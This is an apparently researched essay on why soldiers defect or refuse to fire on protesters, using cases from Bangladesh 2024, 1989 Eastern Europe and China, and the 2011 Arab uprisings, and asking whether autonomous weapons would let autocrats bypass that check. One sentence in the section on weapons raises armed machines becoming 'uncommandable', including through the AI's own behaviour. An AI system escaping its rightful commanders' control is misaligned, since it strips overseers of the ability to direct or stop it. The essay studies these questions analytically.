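# Soldier defection in uprisings and the appeal of machines that cannot refuse orders

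## What is soldier defection, and why does it matter to a ruler?

Soldiers or officers defect when they stop obeying the ruler they serve. A private who quietly aims over the heads of a crowd has defected, and so has a colonel who keeps a battalion in barracks or a general who removes the ruler by force. Defection matters most to autocrats who face mass protest. In 1989, the armies of East Germany and Czechoslovakia stayed in their barracks, and the communist leaders of both countries lost power. The same year, China's army killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around Tiananmen Square, and China's leaders kept power. The army's choice does not always settle the outcome, but few rulers facing mass protest can ignore it. Defection has also become a question about technology, because a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself would let a ruler use force without first getting a soldier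 to cooperate.

### How an order to fire can fail

Police, intelligence agencies, militias and sometimes hired thugs deal with most protests without the army. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) uses the term "dictator's endgame" for the situation in which these forces cannot contain a mostly peaceful movement demanding that the ruler go, and any concessions have failed to send it home. The ruler's survival then depends on the army. Calling out troops weakens the ruler even before anyone fires, because it shows the whole country that routine repression has failed and lets the generals ask for political and economic favours in return for their help.

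Bangladesh came close to this pattern in 2024, although its crowds were not wholly peaceful. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) describes the events in *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025). Students first protested against a quota that reserved 30 percent of public service jobs for descendants of independence-war fighters. By 19 July police, border guards and a paramilitary battalion were shooting at crowds in Dhaka, the capital, and still could not clear the streets. That evening Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina ordered a national curfew and sent out 27,000 soldiers. OHCHR found at least three cases in which soldiers fired on protesters who posed no threat, and army units gave cover to police who were killing people. But on 3 August junior officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they did not wish to shoot at protesters. Two days later hundreds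 of thousands of people marched on central Dhaka, the army mostly let them through, and a military helicopter flew Hasina out.

An order to fire has to pass from the ruler to the top commanders, then to unit officers, and finally to the soldiers with the rifles. If the commanders are reluctant, the ruler may never give the order. Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, point to Tunisia in 2011, Chile in 2019 and the United States in June 2020, where military leaders seem to have made their reluctance clear early enough that they never received an explicit order to use force on protesters. In the United States, President Trump suggested sending 10,000 active-duty troops to confront protests. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary shared their concerns with lawmakers, the secretary expressed doubts in public, and Trump backed down.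 Hundman and Parkinson (2020), in *When Do They Shoot?*, recount that in the first days of that month three of the most senior figures in the US military establishment also issued very similar statements about the oath to the Constitution, which is closely tied to a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders.

If the ruler gives the order, the generals get it first, and early in an uprising they usually obey. Albrecht and Ohl (2016) reached this view in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* from fieldwork on Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. They report more than 100 interviews with soldiers and witnesses in their Washington Post summary, *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*. They argue that a commander who cannot tell which side will win prefers the limited but certain rewards of staying in the elite to a gamble on the opposition.

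That preference can change quickly. The Japan Times (2024), citing two serving officers, reported that on the night before Hasina fled, the army chief and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. An Indian official said the chief then told Hasina's office. In OHCHR's account, however, the chief reassured Hasina late that evening that the security forces could hold Dhaka, and told her only the next morning that the army could not keep the crowd from her residence. Both accounts may be right if the generals met after the meeting with Hasina, or if the chief told Hasina and his generals different things. Either way, she had agreed with her commanders to block the march, by force if necessary, and learned very late that the army would not do it.

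Further down the chain of command, a unit's commander can refuse to pass on the order, or can take the whole unit elsewhere. In Yemen in 2011, General Ali Mohsen joined the opposition and his division followed him because, according to Albrecht and Ohl, he supplied their salaries directly. A refusal at this level can also spread to other units. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reports that CAPSAT, an elite army unit, joined protests against President Andry Rajoelina and claimed control of the military, after which Rajoelina reportedly fled the country. It also reports that when CAPSAT's soldiers left their barracks, they called on the other security forces to "refuse orders to shoot".

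Unwillingness alone does not stop the soldiers and police officers at the bottom of the chain of command from shooting. On 5 August, police at Savar, near Dhaka, shot at marchers, killing and injuring many. Yet several officers from the area told a journalist that their superiors had forced them to deploy and that ordinary police did not want more casualties, according to Prothom Alo's *How Hasina government planned to thwart 'March to Dhaka' on 5 August*. This fits Albrecht and Ohl's finding that lower-ranking soldiers mostly carry out orders when their commanders can watch and punish them, whatever they think of the regime.

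A refusal matters much more when it comes from a senior officer. A general who refuses takes whole formations off the street, whereas a private who refuses removes only one soldier, and the ruler may never hear of it unless the rest of the platoon refuses too.

### The forms of defection

Some researchers use "defection" for any withdrawal of obedience, at any rank. Croissant and colleagues use it only for a decision by the military as an institution. The broader sense is more useful for thinking about machines, since they would replace privates long before they replaced generals.

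| Form | Meaning | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining an order to use force, openly or by staying in barracks | By some witnesses' accounts, junior officers in Bangladesh resisted orders to use firearms against protesters in 2024 | OHCHR |
| Shirking | Appearing to obey while doing little or nothing | Bangladeshi soldiers had orders to help block the march on Dhaka, and largely stood by as it passed | OHCHR |
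| Desertion | Leaving the forces without permission | Syrian conscripts and low-ranking officers left their posts after the uprising of 2011 began | The Washington Post |
| Side-switching | Joining the ruler's opponents | General Mohsen and his division joined Yemen's opposition in 2011 | The Washington Post |
| Loyalty shift | A military's decision, as an institution, not to use large-scale force for the ruler, without seizing power itself | The Philippine armed forces backed the movement against Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 | Croissant and colleagues |
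| Coup | Removal of the ruler by the military or other insiders, using force or the threat of it | Egypt's military removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 | Croissant and colleagues |

The forms of defection overlap. A loyalty shift, for instance, may consist only of a whole army staying in barracks, which is also a refusal. Defection is also easy to miss, and counting only open defiance overstates how often armies obey. In 2011 Tunisia's army declined to do more than protect infrastructure and carry out its constitutional tasks, and it later helped prevent President Ben Ali's regime from returning to office. Brooks and Pion-Berlin complain that some scholars have nonetheless counted it as loyal because it never openly defied an order to fire.

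The kind of disloyalty a ruler should expect depends partly on whether the opposition is violent. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated kinds of disloyalty that earlier datasets had combined. Nonviolent campaigns made shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support for it more likely. Desertion and side-switching were more likely when the campaign was violent. They argue that repressing, fighting and leaving carry different risks and burdens for the security forces in each kind of campaign. If they are right, a ruler facing a peaceful crowd has less reason to fear desertion than shirking, where soldiers report for duty but do very little.

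Desertion by individuals tends to weaken an army slowly, while a decision by its leadership or a large unit to stop defending the ruler can leave him without protection within hours. In Syria, President Bashar al-Assad successfully ordered elite units to attack protesters, and large numbers of soldiers deserted only later. The desertions weakened the army's ability to fight, but they came from the lower ranks and left its structure intact, and Assad was still in power a year after the uprising began. In Yemen, entire units defected with their commanders, which on Albrecht and Ohl's account hastened the government's collapse.

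### Why a ruler cannot simply command

A ruler cannot clear a city square alone and has to rely on soldiers to do it. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person, the principal, has to rely on another, the agent, who wants different things and knows things the principal does not.

Rulers, generals and low-ranking soldiers have different interests. The ruler wants to stay in office. A general wants that too, up to a point, but capable armies often survive a change of regime intact, so a general may have a career under the next government. For low-ranking soldiers, service is mainly a job, perhaps one with poor prospects, and they are the ones who have to shoot and may get shot. Even so, armies repressed in nearly half of the forty endgames from 1946 to 2014 that Croissant and colleagues identified.

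Not knowing what soldiers will do, or why they did it, harms a ruler as much as having different interests from them. Hasina could know that 27,000 soldiers were on the streets, but she could not know in advance whether they would fire. A captain who reports that the crowd was too dense to push back may be telling the truth, and headquarters has little means of checking. Shirking depends on that uncertainty. A ruler can at least see an open refusal, but may go on counting a unit as loyal when it quietly stands by.

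The problem also recurs at every rank. A general is the ruler's agent and also the principal of the colonels below, who are in turn the principals of their majors. Sending someone to watch the soldiers helps, but the watcher is another agent. Assad's overlapping security and intelligence services held down desertion in the spring of 2011 by monitoring and punishing disloyalty, but commanders lost much of their control over the lower ranks as the conflict went on.

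The guardianship dilemma is that a force able to protect a ruler is also able to overthrow that ruler. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, use a formal model to dispute how much this constrains rulers. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by doing nothing while an uprising brings the ruler down.

### Weapons with and without a person at the trigger

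An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International law has no formal definition, but *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses one much like this. Its standard example is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, identifies targets with an algorithm and fires a missile at them. People designed the drone and decided where to send it, but no person takes part in the decision to fire.

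A remotely operated weapon may look identical to an autonomous one from the ground, but a human operator, perhaps in another city, still decides when to fire. This difference matters a great deal to a ruler worried about defection, because the operator can disobey in most of the ways a soldier can, such as refusing, walking out, or shirking by reporting that the camera lost the target. Distance probably makes some of this less likely. Nobody in the crowd can talk to the operator or climb onto the vehicle, and a control room may be easier to supervise than a line of troops at a barricade. A ruler could reasonably hope for fewer refusals from remote operators than from infantry, but could not rule them out.

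An autonomous weapon removes the soldier who could refuse to fire. People must still build, maintain and deploy it, and any of them might refuse. But the ruler needs the consent of fewer people, and none of them has to look at a particular person and decide to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons in war on closely related grounds. They point out that the law of war permits soldiers to use force against legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, and they think this human freedom to hold back is worth protecting even if machines would follow the law more exactly than people do. An autocrat might see the loss of that freedom as an advantage.

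Armed machines, whether autonomous or remotely operated, may become uncommandable, meaning that their rightful commander cannot reliably direct or stop them. The cause could be a fault, a hacker, a disloyal technician or the behaviour of the AI itself. Rulers have long experience of managing generals, whom they can bribe, promote, spy on or dismiss, but almost none of governing through armed machines. An autocrat would have to judge whether having weapons that obey is worth the risk of losing command of them.

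## Why did some armies fire on crowds in 1989 while others held back?

During the peaceful revolutions of 1989 in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, troops held back more because nobody ordered them out than because they refused to shoot, although people often remember them as refusing. In China and Romania, the leaders gave the order and soldiers fired. Machines that cannot refuse orders would therefore change little where the leaders had decided against using force.

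### Beijing

Students had been occupying Tiananmen Square for weeks when Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on 17 May to impose martial law. The next afternoon the army's regional headquarters in Beijing called in Major General Xu Qinxian, who was in hospital with kidney stones. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. His superiors told him to bring 15,000 soldiers into Beijing by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Xu objected and said he did not want to take part.

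For decades historians knew of this refusal mainly from rumours and a few interviews. In late 2025, a six-hour video of Xu's court-martial appeared online. The trial took place on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reports that two historians of the protests see no reason to doubt the footage.

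Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) includes a condensed transcript of Xu's trial. Xu told the judges he had called the protests a mass political movement that needed a political solution. If the leaders had to use force, he thought the police and the paramilitary Armed Police would be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also said that soldiers can identify the enemy in battle but would be unable to tell good people from bad in Beijing. He maintained that the 38th Army should carry out the order but that he personally would not.

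Witnesses at the trial made Xu's refusal sound more political by testifying that he had said the state, not the party, should issue such an order. Xu denied saying this. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, suspects that Xu did suggest a role for the National People's Congress, China's legislature, but never disputed the party's command of the army. If so, Xu was only expressing doubts about one operation, which gave other officers much less to rally around than the prosecutors implied.

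Xu's refusal was also shorter than is commonly believed. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to the 38th Army's political commissar that afternoon. On 19 May his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops, and according to Torigian he even gave instructions on how to prepare. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, had decided the night before to remove Xu from command.

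The 38th Army set off without him on 20 May, but tens of thousands of Beijing residents stopped it by blocking the main intersections. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, draw on interviews with former soldiers and on internal army documents held at Princeton University. One soldier, then 17, was in a convoy of 10,000 that got stuck on Chang'an Avenue, the boulevard leading to the square. For three days students brought the soldiers food, walked them to the toilets and argued with them on the way. Commanders eventually pulled the troops out, partly for fear that their loyalty would waver. The leaders had not yet authorised live fire, so nobody in the convoy had refused an order to shoot.

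The leaders spent the next two weeks making sure a second attempt would work. They mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country. In camps outside the city, soldiers studied Deng's speeches and heard that a subversive minority was trying to overthrow the party. Even so, a senior general told officers on 31 May that some comrades still had doubts about the task. On 3 June the troops received orders to take the square by the next morning at any cost. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, told Jacobs and Buckley that the leaders approved live fire between about 9:30 and 10 that night. They passed the instruction down by word of mouth, without making clear whether soldiers should shoot into the air or into the crowd.

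Under a new commander, the 38th Army shot both people who resisted and bystanders as it advanced. A man who rode with it recalled that the soldiers were frightened and angry as people attacked them with bricks and iron bars, and that they fired first into the air and then into the crowd, without orders. Jacobs and Buckley give estimates of civilian deaths from the hundreds to more than 1,000, and The New York Times notes that some estimates run into the thousands.

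At least one commander avoided the killing by shirking. Xu Feng, who led the 116th Division of the 39th Group Army, learned of the bloodshed on the way in. He kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had broken, while headquarters called repeatedly to ask where the division was. His soldiers never had to decide whether to fire, though the army still took the square.

### Why Xu's refusal did not spread

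Xu spoke only for himself and had already passed on the order, so replacing him was enough to keep the 38th Army available. His superiors cut off his contact with its officers and later assembled them to condemn him and pledge obedience. At his trial, Xu argued that the soldiers would have enforced martial law with or without him because they served the party, not their general.

Other doubters had trouble finding each other. Xu's superiors called him in alone and gave him the order orally. Wu told The New York Times that they may have summoned other generals individually too, to stop them from sharing concerns. Zhang Gang, a former party researcher, told Jacobs and Buckley that Deng and his allies also disconnected many of the special telephones senior officials used to talk to one another. Seven retired generals signed an appeal against using the army, but it had less effect because copies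 circulated in Beijing without anyone knowing whether it was genuine.

News of Xu's defiance reached the ranks as rumours that the 38th Army's officers had resigned en masse. The rumours do not seem to have encouraged other soldiers to refuse orders. A radar operator in the 39th Army remembered that his greatest fear on the way into Beijing was having to fight the 38th, and he took extra ammunition in case he had to. A soldier who hears that another unit has mutinied may conclude that he can safely refuse too, or that the mutineers are about to shoot at him. With little reliable news, at least some soldiers drew the second conclusion.

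The leaders also had far more troops than they needed to take the square, so they could lose a general, and later a whole division, without calling off the operation. Jacobs and Buckley report that fears raised by Xu's stand helped persuade party elders to mobilise so many soldiers.

Torigian puts more weight on Deng's personal authority. For that generation of officers, rejecting Deng meant rejecting the party to which they had devoted their lives. Even Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, accepted Deng's decision as legitimate, though he declined to enforce it. That helps explain why so many unhappy generals went along. But Deng's authority alone did not get the troops through the crowds on 20 May. They got through only after the leaders had isolated the units from the city, brought in many more and authorised live fire.

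### Leipzig

The killings in Beijing had opposite effects on East Germany's leaders and on their protectors in Moscow. Kramer writes in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that hardliners in Eastern Europe spoke with approval of a "Chinese solution", but the death toll shook the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet leadership had already decided in secret that spring not to send troops to rescue any East European government, and the killings strengthened its resolve. It did not tell those governments, for fear of demoralising them, so East Germany's leaders went into the autumn unsure how much help they could expect.

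Protesters had been marching in Leipzig on Mondays, and the authorities prepared to stop the march of 9 October. The day before, the East German leader, Erich Honecker, cabled regional party chiefs to prevent any further disturbances from the outset, leaving the measures to them. Hertle (1999), in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, describes the Leipzig police's plan to keep crowds from forming, which Berlin had confirmed on 6 October. The police assembled about 8,000 people: police, interior ministry reserves, combat units of the Stasi (the secret police), factory militias of armed workers, and some companies of soldiers. Another 5,000 party members and state employees had instructions to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the forces were to split it up, surround the parts and arrest the ringleaders.

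The authorities also tried to frighten people into staying at home. On 6 October a local newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander made clear that the forces were ready to use violence, as Revolution 89's *9 October in Leipzig* recounts. Civil rights activists responded with 30,000 leaflets asking both demonstrators and security forces to avoid violence, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. On the afternoon of 9 October, the conductor Kurt Masur called three senior local Communists to his home. By 4:30 p.m. they had agreed on a statement promising dialogue and appealing for calm, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, and local radio and the churches passed it on.

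The authorities had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came. The march began to move between 6:15 and 6:30 p.m., and at 6:35 the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister to agree that his forces should only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, who chaired the regional command and was the acting party leader in Leipzig, then told the forces to take no action unless someone attacked them or public buildings. There were no attacks, and no one died. Hackenberg had also telephoned Egon Krenz, the party's security chief in Berlin, to ask whether he should still break up the march at the main railway station, but the marchers had passed it by the time Krenz called back.

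Accounts disagree about who called off the operation. The museum in Leipzig credits Hackenberg with revoking the order on his own authority because Honecker could not be reached. Krenz's supporters later claimed that Krenz deserved the credit. Judging by Hertle's timings, Krenz seems to have played a small part in that evening's decision, but Hackenberg was also less alone than the museum suggests. The police got an answer from the interior ministry within minutes through their chain of command, while the party, which had a separate line to its leaders, got no answer in time.

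The clearest disobedience came from militiamen, before the march. Only one of the militia battalions called up appeared at full strength. Five companies reported with between 40 and 58 percent of their members, and Hertle writes that half the fighters had stayed at home or changed sides. If a company had about a hundred members, those five were short roughly 250 people. That was a small loss to a force of 8,000, but it may have mattered more as a warning. Hertle's title, which means that police methods could no longer deal with this phenomenon, comes from a report on the mood in the Leipzig police the next day.

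Hertle attributes the retreat mainly to the size of the crowd. DW adds that the forces had expected violence and did not know how to respond to a peaceful rally. In both accounts, soldiers did not refuse an order to fire, because nobody gave one. Honecker had ordered his officials to prevent a march, but they gave up when they saw how many people had joined it.

Krenz flew to Leipzig on 13 October to prepare for the following Monday, when the authorities expected as many as 150,000 people. An official who went with him says that on the flight home he drafted an order restricting police action to cases of violence. His account appears in RotFuchs (2015), a German communist magazine with an interest in showing the old leadership as peaceable. But Hertle finds in *The Fall of the Wall* (2001) that martial law remained an unspoken option among the party's leaders after 9 October.

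Moscow's attitude helps explain why the East German leadership never attempted a military crackdown. The 380,000 Soviet troops in the country had orders to stay in their barracks, and Soviet officials told the leadership through every available channel that they wanted change without repression. Kramer argues that a crackdown like Beijing's would have needed at least Soviet acquiescence. By the end of October, the government's own economists were also saying that only new West German loans could keep the state solvent, and Hertle points out that violent repression would have ruined any chance of getting them. Local officials called off the attack in Leipzig as the crowd moved past them, but these wider pressures probably did more to stop the leadership from trying again with the army.

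### Prague

On 17 November riot police in Prague beat students marching for political freedom. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Events in 1989* put the crowd at 30,000, while Simmons (1989), in *Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution*, reported 50,000. Nobody died, but a false rumour that the police had killed a student brought many more people onto the streets.

The party looked first to its People's Militia, units of armed workers meant to defend factories against anti-communist forces. On 19 November, party headquarters told regional officials to prepare the militia, among other measures. Local militiamen were unwilling to mobilise against students who were often the same age as their own children, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources*. Their refusal to turn out was much like the one in Leipzig.

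The army was a more serious threat. It had 200,000 soldiers, and in August 1969 it had helped suppress demonstrations on the first anniversary of the Soviet invasion. Tomek, in *Czechoslovakia and its Armed Forces in Times of Change*, writes that the defence minister, General Milán Václavík, ordered preparations for an operation against the new protests. The chosen forces were on standby from 24 November. That day Václavík asked the party's Central Committee to put the army, police and militia on alert and to take over the mass media by force.

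No other member supported him. The party's leaders knew they had no clear backing from Moscow, and the next day the committee announced that it did not intend to use force unless there was a threat to life, property or the foundations of socialism. The transcript *Speech by Premier Ladislav Adamec at the Extraordinary Session* (1989) also shows the party elite choosing against violent repression. That weekend almost 750,000 people demonstrated at Letná, a park above the city. On 30 November the new party leadership told senior officers that only a political solution was possible. Václavík lost his post, and in December his successor promised the opposition leader Václav Havel that the army would stay neutral.

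In Prague, General Václavík asked for permission to use force, but civilian politicians turned him down, so his soldiers never had to choose whether to obey. They might well have refused, and Tomek doubts that many officers shared Václavík's commitment to communism, but this is a guess, because the order never came. Havel, as president, later set up an eight-member commission to investigate how close the army had come to intervening. Maskalík (2013), in *Správa komisie prezidenta ČSFR na prešetrenie činnosti ČSĽA v novembri 1989*, writes that the commission's report led to considerable changes in the high command.

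Research that compares many uprisings can miss the difference between armies that refused to fire and armies that were never ordered to. Croissant and colleagues count both East Germany and Czechoslovakia as loyalty shifts, a label they reserve for armies that held back despite the ruler's order or request. Hertle's and Tomek's evidence indicates that neither army received an order to fire on the crowds. Counting the two cases as defections makes soldiers' disobedience look more important in 1989 than it was.

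### Romania

Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave the order to fire on crowds more than once. Moscow's opposition to violence, which weighed heavily in East Berlin and Prague, did little to restrain him because he depended less on Moscow than the East German and Czechoslovak leaders did. No Soviet troops had been based in Romania since 1958, and his relations with Gorbachev were poor. In August 1989 his government had even urged the other Warsaw Pact states to send troops into Poland to stop Solidarity from taking office.

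The uprising started in the western city of Timișoara, where people gathered in mid-December to protect László Tőkés, a Hungarian pastor facing eviction. On 17 December protesters broke into the local party headquarters. That afternoon, in Bucharest, Ceaușescu berated his defence minister, Vasile Milea, and the heads of the security services for sending out troops without live ammunition. He threatened to dismiss them, and they promised to obey. Soldiers in Timișoara opened fire and killed dozens of people.

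The protests continued despite the shooting. On 20 December workers left Timișoara's factories and filled the centre of the city, and the army pulled its soldiers back to barracks. The next day Ceaușescu addressed a rally in Bucharest to show that he was still in control, but the crowd heckled him on live television. Troops and security forces fired on protesters in the capital that night, killing dozens more, but by morning columns of workers were marching towards the party's headquarters.

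Milea died of a gunshot wound on the morning of 22 December. State radio announced that he was a traitor and had killed himself. A later official investigation also concluded that it was suicide, but many soldiers at the time believed that Ceaușescu had ordered his murder because he refused to fire on the people. Ceaușescu turned to General Victor Stănculescu, who had just returned from the crackdown in Timișoara and had put a healthy leg in plaster, hoping to avoid further duty. Stănculescu ordered the troops back to barracks. Shortly after midday Ceaușescu fled by helicopter from the roof of the headquarters, and soldiers began to side openly with the crowd. On 25 December a military tribunal tried him and his wife, Elena, and a firing squad shot them.

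Ceaușescu wanted the army to shoot on both 17 and 22 December, but the position of the soldiers and their commanders changed between those dates. On the 17th they faced an uprising in one city, under a ruler who looked secure and was threatening to sack their minister. By the 22nd the protests had reached the capital, the crowds included many industrial workers, and the whole country had watched Ceaușescu lose control of his own rally. Milea's death removed the man at the top of the chain of command, and by calling him a traitor the regime told every soldier that the army's leadership had split from the ruler. His death also put the troops under Stănculescu, a general who was already looking for a way out. Stănculescu was not objecting on principle, and a Romanian court later convicted him for his part in the Timișoara killings.

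Most of the deaths in Romania came after the army had changed sides. The usual count is 1,104 people killed, 162 before Ceaușescu fled and 942 afterwards. Rumours spread that loyalist "terrorists" were attacking from all directions, and soldiers and armed civilians shot at suspected terrorists, at each other and at passers-by. At Bucharest's Otopeni airport on 23 December, soldiers killed about 40 interior ministry troops who had come to reinforce them. Romanian prosecutors later accused the country's new leaders of encouraging the panic. Even when a defection saves a crowd from its ruler, it can leave armed units unsure whose orders to follow or whom to trust.

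Croissant and colleagues set out to classify each army's initial reaction. They record Romania as a loyalty shift, although its army fired on the crowds at first. The same soldiers, under the same ruler, obeyed for several days and then stopped.

### Where machines would have mattered

Bucharest on 22 December is the best evidence from 1989 that an army can bring down a ruler by ceasing to obey. Ceaușescu wanted force and his troops had been supplying it, but he lost power within hours of their stopping. General Stănculescu sent the troops away, and he could have done the same with machines under his command. Weapons that needed no soldiers might have kept firing, but only if Ceaușescu himself or someone more loyal had controlled them.

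In Beijing, students fed the soldiers, argued with them and made them cry, and a divisional commander kept his troops in the suburbs by pretending that his radio was broken. None of this would have stopped machines, which might have reached the square on 20 May instead of 4 June. But Deng got what he wanted with human soldiers, so machines could at most have given him the same result sooner.

Leipzig and Prague are harder to interpret. The half-empty militia companies in Leipzig and the reluctant militiamen in Czechoslovakia may have made leaders fear that soldiers would refuse too. A ruler with reliable machines would not have feared this, but to fire on the crowds he would still have had to defy Moscow and, in East Germany, do without West German loans.

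The Leipzig march bears on whether distance makes it easier to order an attack. Interior ministry officials in Berlin watched it on a live television feed without sound, far from the crowd, and none of them would have had to fire a weapon. The pictures shocked them too, and they agreed to let the march go ahead. Their chief of staff, Karl-Heinz Wagner, gave the practical reason that there was no way to push so many people off the ring road. Armed machines might have been able to clear the road by massacring the marchers, and historians cannot know whether the officials would have used them.

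## What did the armies do in the Arab uprisings of 2011?

Mass protests spread from Tunisia to five other Arab countries in about three months. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies let their presidents fall, Libya's and Yemen's split, and Syria's and Bahrain's attacked the protesters. Barany (2011), in *The Role of the Military*, writes that all six rulers ordered their forces to suppress the protests, by lethal means if necessary. That is doubtful for Tunisia and Egypt, where people remember soldiers as having refused such an order but it may never have been given. The same is true of East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1989.

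Most of the starting dates below come from *Arab Uprisings and Armed Forces*, a comparison of the same six countries published by DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies security forces. The labels for each army's first reaction come from Croissant and colleagues.

| Country | Protests began | What the armed forces did | Label in Croissant and colleagues | The ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | Guarded buildings but mostly let protesters act | Loyalty shift | Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 |
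| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | Stood by for two weeks, then removed the president | Coup | Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011 |
| Bahrain | 14 February 2011 | Held together and attacked protesters | Repression | King Hamad kept his throne |
| Libya | 15 February 2011 | Split: eastern garrisons left, brigades run by the ruler's family fought on | Repression | Rebels killed Qaddafi on 20 October 2011 |
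| Yemen | Early 2011 | Split: an armoured division and many regular units left, the Republican Guard stayed | Repression | Saleh gave up power in a negotiated deal |
| Syria | March 2011 | Core units stayed loyal while many individual soldiers deserted | Repression | Assad held on until December 2024 |

### Tunisia and "the man who said no"

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, ran a police state and kept his army small and out of politics. He had an estimated 130,000 to 150,000 police officers and only 35,000 soldiers. On 17 December 2010 a fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after police confiscated his scales. As protests spread from his town, Ben Ali sent the police against them and left the army in its barracks for three weeks.

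According to the best-known account, Ben Ali ordered General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, to use force on the crowds, and Ammar refused. The press called him "the man who said no". Barany accepts the story. DCAF, drawing on accounts published at the time, adds that Ben Ali tried to sack Ammar and that Ammar told the president he was "finished".

In April 2011 Ammar told a military court that nobody had instructed him to shoot demonstrators and that his refusal was a false rumour, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*, an essay drawn from a book by the political scientist Sharan Grewal. Three months later a blogger, Yassine Ayari, wrote that he had made the story up. His father, a colonel, had told him in early January that the army had no orders to get involved. Ayari wanted to destabilise the regime and thought Tunisians needed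 a hero. The rumour spread on Facebook, and newspapers reported it from 11 January, some warning that they could not confirm it.

Ayari may exaggerate his own part, since dozens of activists were spreading stories that month. But Ammar's account is more believable because it gave up credit for the act that had made him the most popular man in Tunisia. Ben Ali's behaviour also supports it. On 14 January the president put Ammar in charge of the Interior Ministry's operations room, and that evening he phoned Ammar from his plane to ask whether it was safe to come back. He is unlikely to have done either if Ammar had just defied him.

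The main evidence on the other side concerns a different order. The head of Tunisia's commission on abuses during the revolt said that Ben Ali had ordered air strikes on a district of Kasserine, a western city, and that the forces never carried them out (Ahram Online, *Tunisia probe says ex-president ordered demo air strikes*). If he was right, someone in the chain of command may have disobeyed or stalled, but not necessarily Ammar.

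The soldiers below Ammar did defect, mostly by shirking. From 8 January Ben Ali sent troops to guard police stations, ruling-party offices and other sites, which freed the police to confront the crowds. Ammar complied each time. But when protesters attacked those buildings, the soldiers on guard typically did not intervene, and a few tried to shield protesters from the police. Evidence in New Lines Magazine suggests that the reluctance came from junior officers and their men, though Brooks and Pion-Berlin attribute it to the army's leadership.

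The false story about Ammar helped cause real defections. Police officers who believed it expected no help from the army, and on the evening of 13 January some of them handed in their weapons at army barracks. The next afternoon Colonel Samir Tarhouni, who led the Anti-Terrorism Brigade, took 11 men to the airport and arrested 28 of the president's in-laws as they tried to leave the country. Other police and National Guard units joined him, bringing his force to about 170 men. The head of the presidential guard told Ben Ali that he could no longer ensure the president's safety, and Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia, expecting to return. Al Arabiya reported that officials decided to keep him out at an overnight meeting in the Interior Ministry.

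Ben Ali therefore lost power after a mutiny in his police, some of whom had given up partly because of a false rumour that soldiers had refused orders. Tunisians believed the rumour because they knew that their conscripts could refuse and thought they probably would.

Tunisian soldiers did fire on civilians, however, in the panic after Ben Ali left. Justice Info's *Remembering January 2011 with Light on Tunisia Army Abuses* reports that the army shot dead 20 people on 15 January, 10 the next day and 6 the day after. Some of those who fired were military academy students called in as reinforcements. In February 2022 Ammar appeared in a Tunis court as a defendant over five deaths during the breakup of a sit-in in February 2011, according to Justice Info's *Tunisia*. He denied responsibility. These shootings are a reason for caution about a retired general's claim, in New Lines Magazine, that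 the army of 2011 would not have shot other Tunisians.

### Egypt in 2011 and 2013

Egypt's generals had far more to lose than Tunisia's. Every president since 1952 had come from the military. The armed forces ran businesses from farming to tourism, and the luckiest retired generals earned at least $16,670 a month as directors of state companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) notes that the generals opposed President Hosni Mubarak's attempts to pass the presidency to his son Gamal, a civilian. But MERIP's *Why the Egyptian Army Didn't Shoot* (2013), which draws on interviews with retired officers, treats this as a disagreement between allies.

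Protests began in Egypt on 25 January, and when the police lines collapsed on 28 January, Mubarak ordered the army into the streets. Tanks parked in Tahrir Square, the centre of the protests in Cairo, and their drivers joined the chanting. But on 2 February, Mubarak's supporters rode into the crowd on horses and camels, with whips and clubs, and the soldiers did nothing to stop them. Army units also detained and abused protesters elsewhere. The generals were giving Mubarak time to send people home with concessions. A senior officer later said that if Mubarak had succeeded, "we would have pulled our people back to the barracks."

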